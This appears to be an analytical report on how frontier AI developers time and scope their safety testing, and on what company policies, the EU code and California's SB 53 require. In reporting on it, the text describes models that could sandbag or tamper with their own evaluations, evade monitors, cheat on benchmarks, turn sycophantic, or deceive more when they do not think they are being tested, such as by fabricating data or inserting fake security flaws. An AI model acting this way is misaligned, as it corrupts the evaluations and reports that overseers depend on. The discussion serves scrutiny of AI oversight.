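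Anthropic also runs fewer tests on some models. According to its *Claude 4.1 System Card*, when it released Opus 4.1 in August 2025, 75 days after Opus 4, it judged the upgrade too small for its policy to require new dangerous-capability tests, but ran automated ones voluntarily. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, it used only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons because the model was not among its most capable. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub, which summarises its system cards, that Haiku 5.5 did better than the much larger Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test about RNA sequences. It discounts this result because Haiku 5.5 struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences. Testing weaker models less is sensible if it leaves time to test the strongest ones thoroughly.

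### Opus 4.6 helped to fix its own tests

Another way to save time is to let AI models do some of the evaluation work. Anthropic describes a risk of this approach in the Opus 4.6 card, under the heading "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". Its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively, through the programming tool Claude Code, to debug the software for testing Opus 4.6, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure.

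Anthropic was concerned that a model with harmful goals could use such access to influence the tests of its abilities, for example by making itself look less capable than it was. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because it thought its standard training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one.

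The second reason is partly circular, since some of the evidence may have come from software that the model had helped to fix. But Anthropic also had reports from employees who used the model, and the UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs ran their own tests. These outside tests matter more when a company uses a model to repair the software used to test it, though the institute had only three working days with Opus 4.6.

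Anthropic had also found that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without automated monitors noticing. This makes the absence of visible tampering slightly less reassuring, though it doesn't suggest that the model tampered with anything.

A model can also distort a test by mistake. Suppose it solves 60 of 200 hacking tasks, runs out of time on 40 and fails the rest. Its score is 30% if the software counts unfinished tasks as failures and 37.5% if the software leaves them out. If the threshold is 35%, the few lines of code that handle unfinished tasks determine whether the model crosses it. If the model rewrites those lines while fixing another problem, an engineer in a hurry may accept the change without noticing the effect on the score.

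Anthropic warns that teams may accept code they don't fully understand while development schedules remain compressed, and says it is monitoring this risk and working to reduce it. One simple precaution would be to run the changed software on an older model whose score is known. If the score differs, someone should find out why before using the software on the new model.

### Claude models as graders

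Anthropic uses AI models to grade answers as well as to fix software. To test whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 treats political views fairly, it gave the model 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing perspectives, and another Claude model graded the answers. It also had an AI model review about 4,100 simulated sessions for misleading behaviour. At ten minutes per session, one person would need about 683 hours, or 17 working weeks, to do that review. Without AI graders, Anthropic would have to use a far smaller sample or publish the results much later.

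A test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that the evaluators are largely models from the same family as the one under test, so their favourable verdicts may only reflect shared assumptions. If training has taught every Claude model to treat a certain kind of flattery as politeness, a Claude grader may overlook it in thousands of sessions, and a larger sample would not help. The critique concludes that some of Anthropic's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify, but it does not conclude that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

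To check for favouritism, Mowshowitz suggests giving a Claude grader transcripts from Claude models and from other companies' models, then comparing its ratings with those of a different judge. If the Claude grader rates only the Claude models higher than the other judge does, it is probably biased towards its own family. The check would work less well for faults that all current models share, because the second judge might miss them too.

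### Mythos Preview's review of the Opus 4.7 card

Anthropic had another AI model, Mythos Preview, review a near-final draft of the alignment section of Opus 4.7's safety report. That section covers Opus 4.7's behaviour and any sign of harmful goals. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to relevant internal Slack discussions and asked it to compare the draft with them, looking for misrepresentations or missing concerns. It then printed Mythos Preview's answer in the report.

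In its review, Mythos Preview wrote that the section was "a fair summary" but that some of its summary points were milder than the detailed text or the researchers' own language. It added that "this assessment was assembled under real time pressure". According to the review, the researchers had wanted more time to resolve open questions and had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. It advised readers to weigh the conclusions accordingly. AllThings.How reports that Anthropic broadly agreed with the review. That agreement matters more than the model's opinion because it makes the remark about time pressure close to an admission by the company.

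The main open question was about evaluation awareness. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that Opus 4.7 uses to recognise a test, deception increased slightly more than it had in earlier models under the same intervention. In these tests, the model sometimes made up data or claimed to be human. After failing to find real security flaws in some code, it inserted fake ones. Anthropic considered the overall effect modest but found the results moderately concerning, because some of the model's honesty might depend on its belief that it is being tested.

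With more time, Anthropic might have been able to explain why the model became more deceptive. Suppressing internal signals can disrupt a model in other ways, so the loss of test awareness may not account for all of the extra deception. But the cause was one of the worst questions to leave open at launch, because the finding bears directly on whether the other behaviour tests predict how Opus 4.7 acts in real use.

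Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic asked Mythos Preview only whether the draft matched the internal discussions, not whether those discussions were right about Opus 4.7. If the researchers had missed a serious fault, an accurate summary of their discussions would have left it out too. He also doubts that the model felt free to say everything it thought, and suggests letting selected outsiders question it at length.

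He supports another proposal, to test whether the reviewer's answer depends on the facts. Anthropic could delete a major concern from the draft and ask Mythos Preview for a new review. If the model still called the altered draft fair, its approval of the real one would mean little. If it noticed the omission, there would be more reason to trust it, at least to catch omissions of that kind.

The reviewer, Mythos Preview, was also not independent of the model under review, Opus 4.7. A training mistake had let Opus 4.7's written reasoning influence its rewards in 7.8% of episodes, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good rather than reasoning that reveals what it is doing. Anthropic had made the same mistake with Mythos Preview, so the reviewer may have had the same fault. It could still usefully compare a draft with Slack messages, but an outside reviewer with the same access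 would be more convincing.

### Errors and late reports

The known errors in the Opus 4.6 card are small. Anthropic published the card on February 5, 2026, and on February 10 corrected the model's score on MMMU-Pro, a test with images, from 70.7% to 70.6%. A week later it lowered the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, from 53.1% to 53.0%, because a better check had found three more cases of cheating. On March 6, corrections to the web-research test lowered two scores by 0.24 points each.

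None of these changes affected a dangerous-capability result. They also aren't clear evidence of haste, because Anthropic found most of the errors only after improving its software for detecting cheating. The corrections were small because the software had missed few cases. If a model cheated as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, an unfinished check could change a result completely.

The corrections to the Mythos Preview card further show how hard it is to write a report while the material is still changing. A day after publication, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from Opus 4.6. It also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, because the card had described an outdated version of that group's report. A system card can describe an outdated version of a model in the same way.

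Some reports, or parts of them, are published after the model is released. Anthropic had promised a separate report on the risk of sabotage for every new frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on difficult judgments about whether a model had crossed its threshold for automated research. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on February 10, five days after launch, and rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". Anthropic had written in the card that it had already prepared the report, so the delay doesn't show that it released the model before finishing the analysis. But customers and employees were using Opus 4.6 before outsiders could examine the argument.

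OpenAI added a section on the model's written reasoning to the o3 card on April 24, 2025, eight days after launch. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 but did not publish a model card until mid-April. Calling a version experimental makes little difference to the risk if the public can already use it.

Anthropic has had gaps as well. According to systems-analysis.ru, the first Claude and two versions of the smaller Claude Instant, all from 2023, have no card of their own. Every model on the site's list since 2024 has a card or an addendum. Model updates now get more attention too. When OpenAI improved o1 in December 2024, 12 days after launch, the revised card did not cover the new version. In October 2026, the company published a dated addendum for an update to GPT-6 Luna.

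### Would more time have changed the conclusions?

Anthropic's statements about time pressure don't show that it would have reached different conclusions with a longer schedule. For Opus 4.6, its decision on automated AI research depended mainly on qualitative impressions and a staff survey. A few more weeks would have allowed a larger survey and longer tasks. But Anthropic wrote that parts of its thresholds are inherently uncertain or require more sophisticated measurements than it has, and extra time before one launch might not have resolved either problem.

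Opus 4.7 is a better candidate. If further experiments had shown that the model was much less honest when it didn't suspect a test, Anthropic would have had reason to train it further or restrict its use. The experiments might instead have shown that the method used to suppress the model's awareness of being tested caused most of the effect. Anthropic released the model without knowing which was true, and it wasn't more worried mainly because the effect was modest.

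Anthropic revised one of its general conclusions in 2026. In the card for Opus 5, published on July 24, Anthropic wrote that it had assessed its most capable generally available model, Claude Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying properties. In August it raised its estimate of this risk from very low to low because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It is unclear whether a slower review in July would have found those incidents. They came from how models had behaved in the tests, so at least some of the evidence may already have been in the company's own records, unread.

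## What do company policies and laws require of the tested version and the testing time?

Company policies and laws generally require developers to assess a new model's risks before or around its release, but most let the developer choose which checkpoint to test and how long to test it. The European Union's code of practice has the strictest requirements on both. California's law sets a clear date for the report, but lets each company decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

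The table compares four sets of rules: OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and California's SB 53, a transparency law for the most advanced models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | EU code | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version to test | One that approximates the "deployment candidate" | No particular checkpoint | The model going on the market | Left to the developer's own framework |
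| What triggers a new assessment | A new frontier model, or a change that might cross a threshold | The next periodic report, or a significantly more capable model | A release, or a material change | A new or "substantially modified" model |
| Minimum testing time | None | None | 20 business days, as a guide | None |
| When the report is due | No fixed date | Every three to six months | By release, with a short delay possible | By release |

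The policies are voluntary, and companies can change them. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, much of which dates to 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On September 1, OpenAI still used the framework's existing threshold to classify Astra as Critical.

SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It makes a company's voluntary promises legally binding only if they appear in the document the company publishes to comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal requirements, which also covers the EU code, and Anthropic handles them in separate documents too. A company could therefore break a promise in its voluntary policy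 without breaking the law.

The EU code is voluntary too, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. New York's RAISE Act, which resembles the California law, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### Which version must a developer test?

OpenAI used to plan tests of several versions of each model. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, called for testing the base model, versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, the model with its safeguards in place, and checkpoints during training.

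In 2025, OpenAI stopped repeating capability tests on the model with safeguards, a practice it called "flawed", and decided to assess each safeguard more thoroughly instead. This makes sense, since refusals can hide a model's abilities.

OpenAI's 2025 framework focuses on the model the company intends to deploy. Testers should estimate the full capability an attacker could get from that model, using the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses, which may be a separate model. OpenAI therefore has to reach a conclusion about the model it plans to deploy but doesn't have to run every test on its exact weights. It could still test a near-final checkpoint and argue that the results apply to the final model, as it did for o1.

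Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, applied to a model that was dangerous at any stage of its training, even if later safety training made it refuse harmful requests. Anthropic recognised that a partly trained model may look weaker than it is because it hasn't yet had all its fine-tuning, so the company promised to fine-tune such models before testing them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept part of this approach. Testers had to use models without safety training that could hide their abilities, and at least fine-tune them to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. Such fine-tuning is a good way to reduce the formatting errors that can make a checkpoint's score too low. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to report test results for each model the policy covers, but doesn't specify which checkpoint they should come from.

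California doesn't require tests on a particular version either. A large developer has to summarise the risk assessments it made under its own framework, their results, and the role of any outside evaluators. Those results could come from a checkpoint, but the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A company that knowingly presented a weak checkpoint's scores as those of a much more capable released model might break this rule.

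The EU code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. If the developer later makes a change that seriously weakens the case for accepting those risks, it must complete a new assessment before releasing the changed version. This is the strongest of the four rules on modified models, although the developer is still the first to judge how much a change matters.

### Effective compute as a trigger

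Early company policies tied new tests to increases in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. If a developer triples the computing power and makes its training methods three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

Developers estimate effective compute from a model's performance. They first measure how much a baseline model improves when they train it with more computing power. If a new model performs as well as the baseline would with four times the computing power, its effective compute is four times the baseline's. In 2023, Anthropic suggested measuring performance by how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before.

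The companies chose different intervals between tests. OpenAI planned to test whenever effective compute more than doubled or its researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic tested every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

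A trigger based on effective compute can miss gains from post-training. In 2025, Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, so the figure would not reflect what the model learned afterwards. Adding post-training compute would not help much, because if post-training uses a tenth as much compute as pretraining, the total rises by only 10%, far too little to trigger a new test even under OpenAI's rule. Yet the last stage of post-training raised the larger Apertus model's tool-use score by 12.5 points.

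In principle, a developer could test the model after post-training and convert the capability gain into an equivalent amount of pretraining. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it had no precise metric for this, so it counted calendar time instead. After six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, a model needed a full assessment even if its effective compute had not risen fourfold. This is better than ignoring post-training, but it treats six months of minor fixes the same as six months of rapid progress.

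Google DeepMind has since announced a third version of its framework, with more areas of risk and a more detailed assessment process (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). When a model reaches one of the company's capability thresholds, Google DeepMind reviews the case that the model is safe before releasing it, and also before some large internal deployments. The review depends on what the model can do rather than on how much computing power went into it, but the company has to test the model at the right time to know that it has reached a threshold.

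### How progress can use up a safety buffer

Anthropic added a safety buffer in 2023 because a model could become dangerous between tests. It wanted its tests to give a warning when a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. Testing after every fourfold increase would leave some margin if training continued during the tests.

Suppose a model scores just below the warning level, so it would need about six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. The developer trains it until effective compute has risen fourfold, then starts the next round of tests. Training continues during the tests and adds another 30%. The total increase is 5.2-fold (4 × 1.3), which is less than six, so the model is still below the dangerous level.

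Now suppose the developer has also improved the model's tool use in post-training, and the gain is equivalent to multiplying effective compute by 1.5. The total becomes 4 × 1.3 × 1.5 = 7.8. The model has passed the dangerous level before the developer has the new results, even though the developer followed the testing schedule. Pausing training during the tests would bring the total down to 6, which leaves no margin. If training continued, the developer would have to test after a threefold increase to stay just within the buffer.

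A fixed time between tests has a similar weakness. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, it grows threefold in six months, and a sixfold buffer leaves room for one more doubling. If growth speeds up to 81-fold a year, effective compute grows ninefold in six months, and the same buffer is too small.

In practice, Anthropic could not measure the buffer this precisely. For its autonomy tests, it instead set a low threshold for a warning. A task counted as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, and the model reached the warning level if it passed half the tasks. This is cautious, but it doesn't show that there is a sixfold buffer between the model and dangerous capabilities.

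Anthropic (2026) reviews the company's first year under the policy and lists several problems. In one area, the company had not designed its tests around the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not give the confident predictions this required, so it relied on observations and rough predictions. Anthropic thought this posed little risk at the time, because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew.

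In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts of how much a model might improve before the next full tests. It could also allow less than a fourfold increase before those tests if a model was only just below a threshold. Dropping a number it could not justify was more honest, but outsiders lost a definite rule to check, and a company under pressure can more easily make an informal forecast too optimistic.

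### When does a modified model need new tests?

OpenAI's current framework applies to any deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. This includes every frontier model it plans to release, internal agents that are much more capable than earlier systems, and major changes to how people can use an existing model, such as letting them fine-tune it. The framework has no fixed interval based on computing power.

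The rule for small updates is harder to apply. OpenAI's rule covers "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability" (distilled models are trained to imitate another model). But OpenAI may not discover an unexpected increase unless it tests the update first. A quick paired re-test of every update would help.

Even then, the framework would miss changes in behaviour that don't affect the capabilities it tracks. The GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic would probably not have triggered new preparedness evaluations, because it didn't increase the model's ability to build weapons, hack or automate AI research.

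California requires a new report for a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law doesn't set a percentage or number of training steps that counts as substantial. Large developers have to explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer can adapt its definition to the kinds of changes it makes, but it has an incentive to choose one that requires fewer reports.

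If the law had applied in December 2024, for example, OpenAI would have needed to publish a report when it released o1, but it could have used results from the near-final checkpoint. OpenAI's own definition of a substantial modification would have partly determined whether it needed another report for the improved version 12 days later.

The EU code is more specific, giving further post-training, new tools and extra computing power at the time of use as examples of changes that may require an updated report. During development, companies also run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, based for example on time, training compute, stages of development or access to tools. These triggers cover gains that effective compute may not reflect, but they won't help much if the developer chooses points too far apart or uses tests that can't detect the change.

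Anthropic's first policy also covered mistakes discovered after release. If testers found that a model could pass the warning level with better elicitation, Anthropic promised to stop offering it to new customers and check whether existing uses were safe. The other triggers mostly concern changes to the model.

### How much time must testers have?

Of the four sets of rules in the table, only the EU code suggests a minimum testing time. It treats at least 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers have usually had less. Anthropic published a system card every 22 days on average in 2026, and a company releasing models that often would have to test some of them at the same time to give each one 28 days. The guideline also doesn't guarantee 20 business days with the final weights.

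OpenAI runs its automated preparedness evaluations on every covered model before deployment, but doesn't promise a minimum testing time. Its Safety Advisory Group can request deeper tests, including tests by outside experts. If OpenAI thinks a deployment needs independent capability tests, it will arrange them "when available and feasible". This wording lets the company skip an outside test that doesn't fit its schedule or for which no qualified testers are available.

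Anthropic's earlier policies set deadlines for finishing tests but no minimum testing time. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic would ideally finish testing and decide on the model's capabilities within about a month of the model qualifying for a full assessment. A deadline keeps the company from putting off its tests, but testers can still rush them.

Anthropic found that its original three-month interval between evaluations was too short. In 2024 it finished one round three days late because its teams needed more time to improve elicitation. Some tests also lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated the models, but it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

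The longer interval gave teams more time for each assessment but also allowed more progress between assessments. Anthropic had found that the shorter interval forced teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods.

The 2026 policy sets neither of these intervals for full capability tests. Anthropic promises to delay development and release if it needs more time to show that catastrophic risk is under control, but only in limited circumstances. For example, the company must have, or be about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and must have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, but doesn't commit to pausing.

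In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators could prepare tests early and might learn about changes to the model in time to ask for a re-test. The first phase at OpenAI, announced in November, focuses on alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so it may do less for tests of dangerous capabilities. It would improve those tests only if evaluators also received the right versions, enough time and computing power, and permission to publish unfavourable results.

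AI companies also signed an accord with the White House in September. Because it is voluntary, it gives outsiders no legal means to force a company to test the final model or allow more time for testing.

### Does a separate risk report solve the deadline problem?

The laws still require some reporting at launch. California requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. Under the EU code, the company sends a more detailed model report to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if the company acts in good faith and provides an interim report. Signatories update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

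Anthropic now publishes its broader risk analysis separately from individual releases, in a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its publicly available models and some internal ones. In it, Anthropic describes how the models' capabilities, behaviour and safeguards affect the overall risk, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic still publishes system cards with new models.

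The main advantage is that nobody has to finish the whole analysis on launch day. The writers can also describe the company's models as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced this rule in July 2026 so that it could write more thorough reports without adding recent changes at short notice. A late checkpoint might therefore disrupt the system card but not the Risk Report.

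Reports about several models can also cover risks that a card for one model might miss, such as employees giving newer models more access to the company's systems. Anthropic promises to review how it decided to deploy certain internal models between reports, and whether those decisions still look reasonable given new information.

The disadvantage is that a new model may go without this analysis for months. Suppose a Risk Report covers models available on March 1 and comes out on March 31. If Anthropic releases another model on March 2 and publishes its next report six months after the first, on September 30, the new model will have been in use for 212 days without appearing in a Risk Report. At its average pace in 2026, the company could release about nine more models in that time.

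Anthropic reduces this gap by publishing a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It has 30 days to publish one after judging that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research. But a new model that is no more capable than its predecessors could still be more willing to deceive people or easier to misuse. For such a model, readers would have to rely on the system card until the next Risk Report.

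GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in its policy that it won't follow. Its assessment of the new policy depends on how Anthropic carries it out and whether other companies use it as an excuse to weaken theirs.

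Zvi Mowshowitz is more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. He also wonders whether Anthropic avoided firm commitments so that it couldn't violate SB 53 or the RAISE Act. That is only a suspicion, but laws that make companies follow their own policies do give them a reason to avoid precise promises, because a regulator can more easily show that a precise promise was broken.

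Outside review could make the Risk Reports more convincing. Anthropic requires it when a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the overall risk. A trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report. By then, it may already have approved the report and released the models, in which case the review can still lead to new safeguards or a withdrawal but can't influence the initial release.
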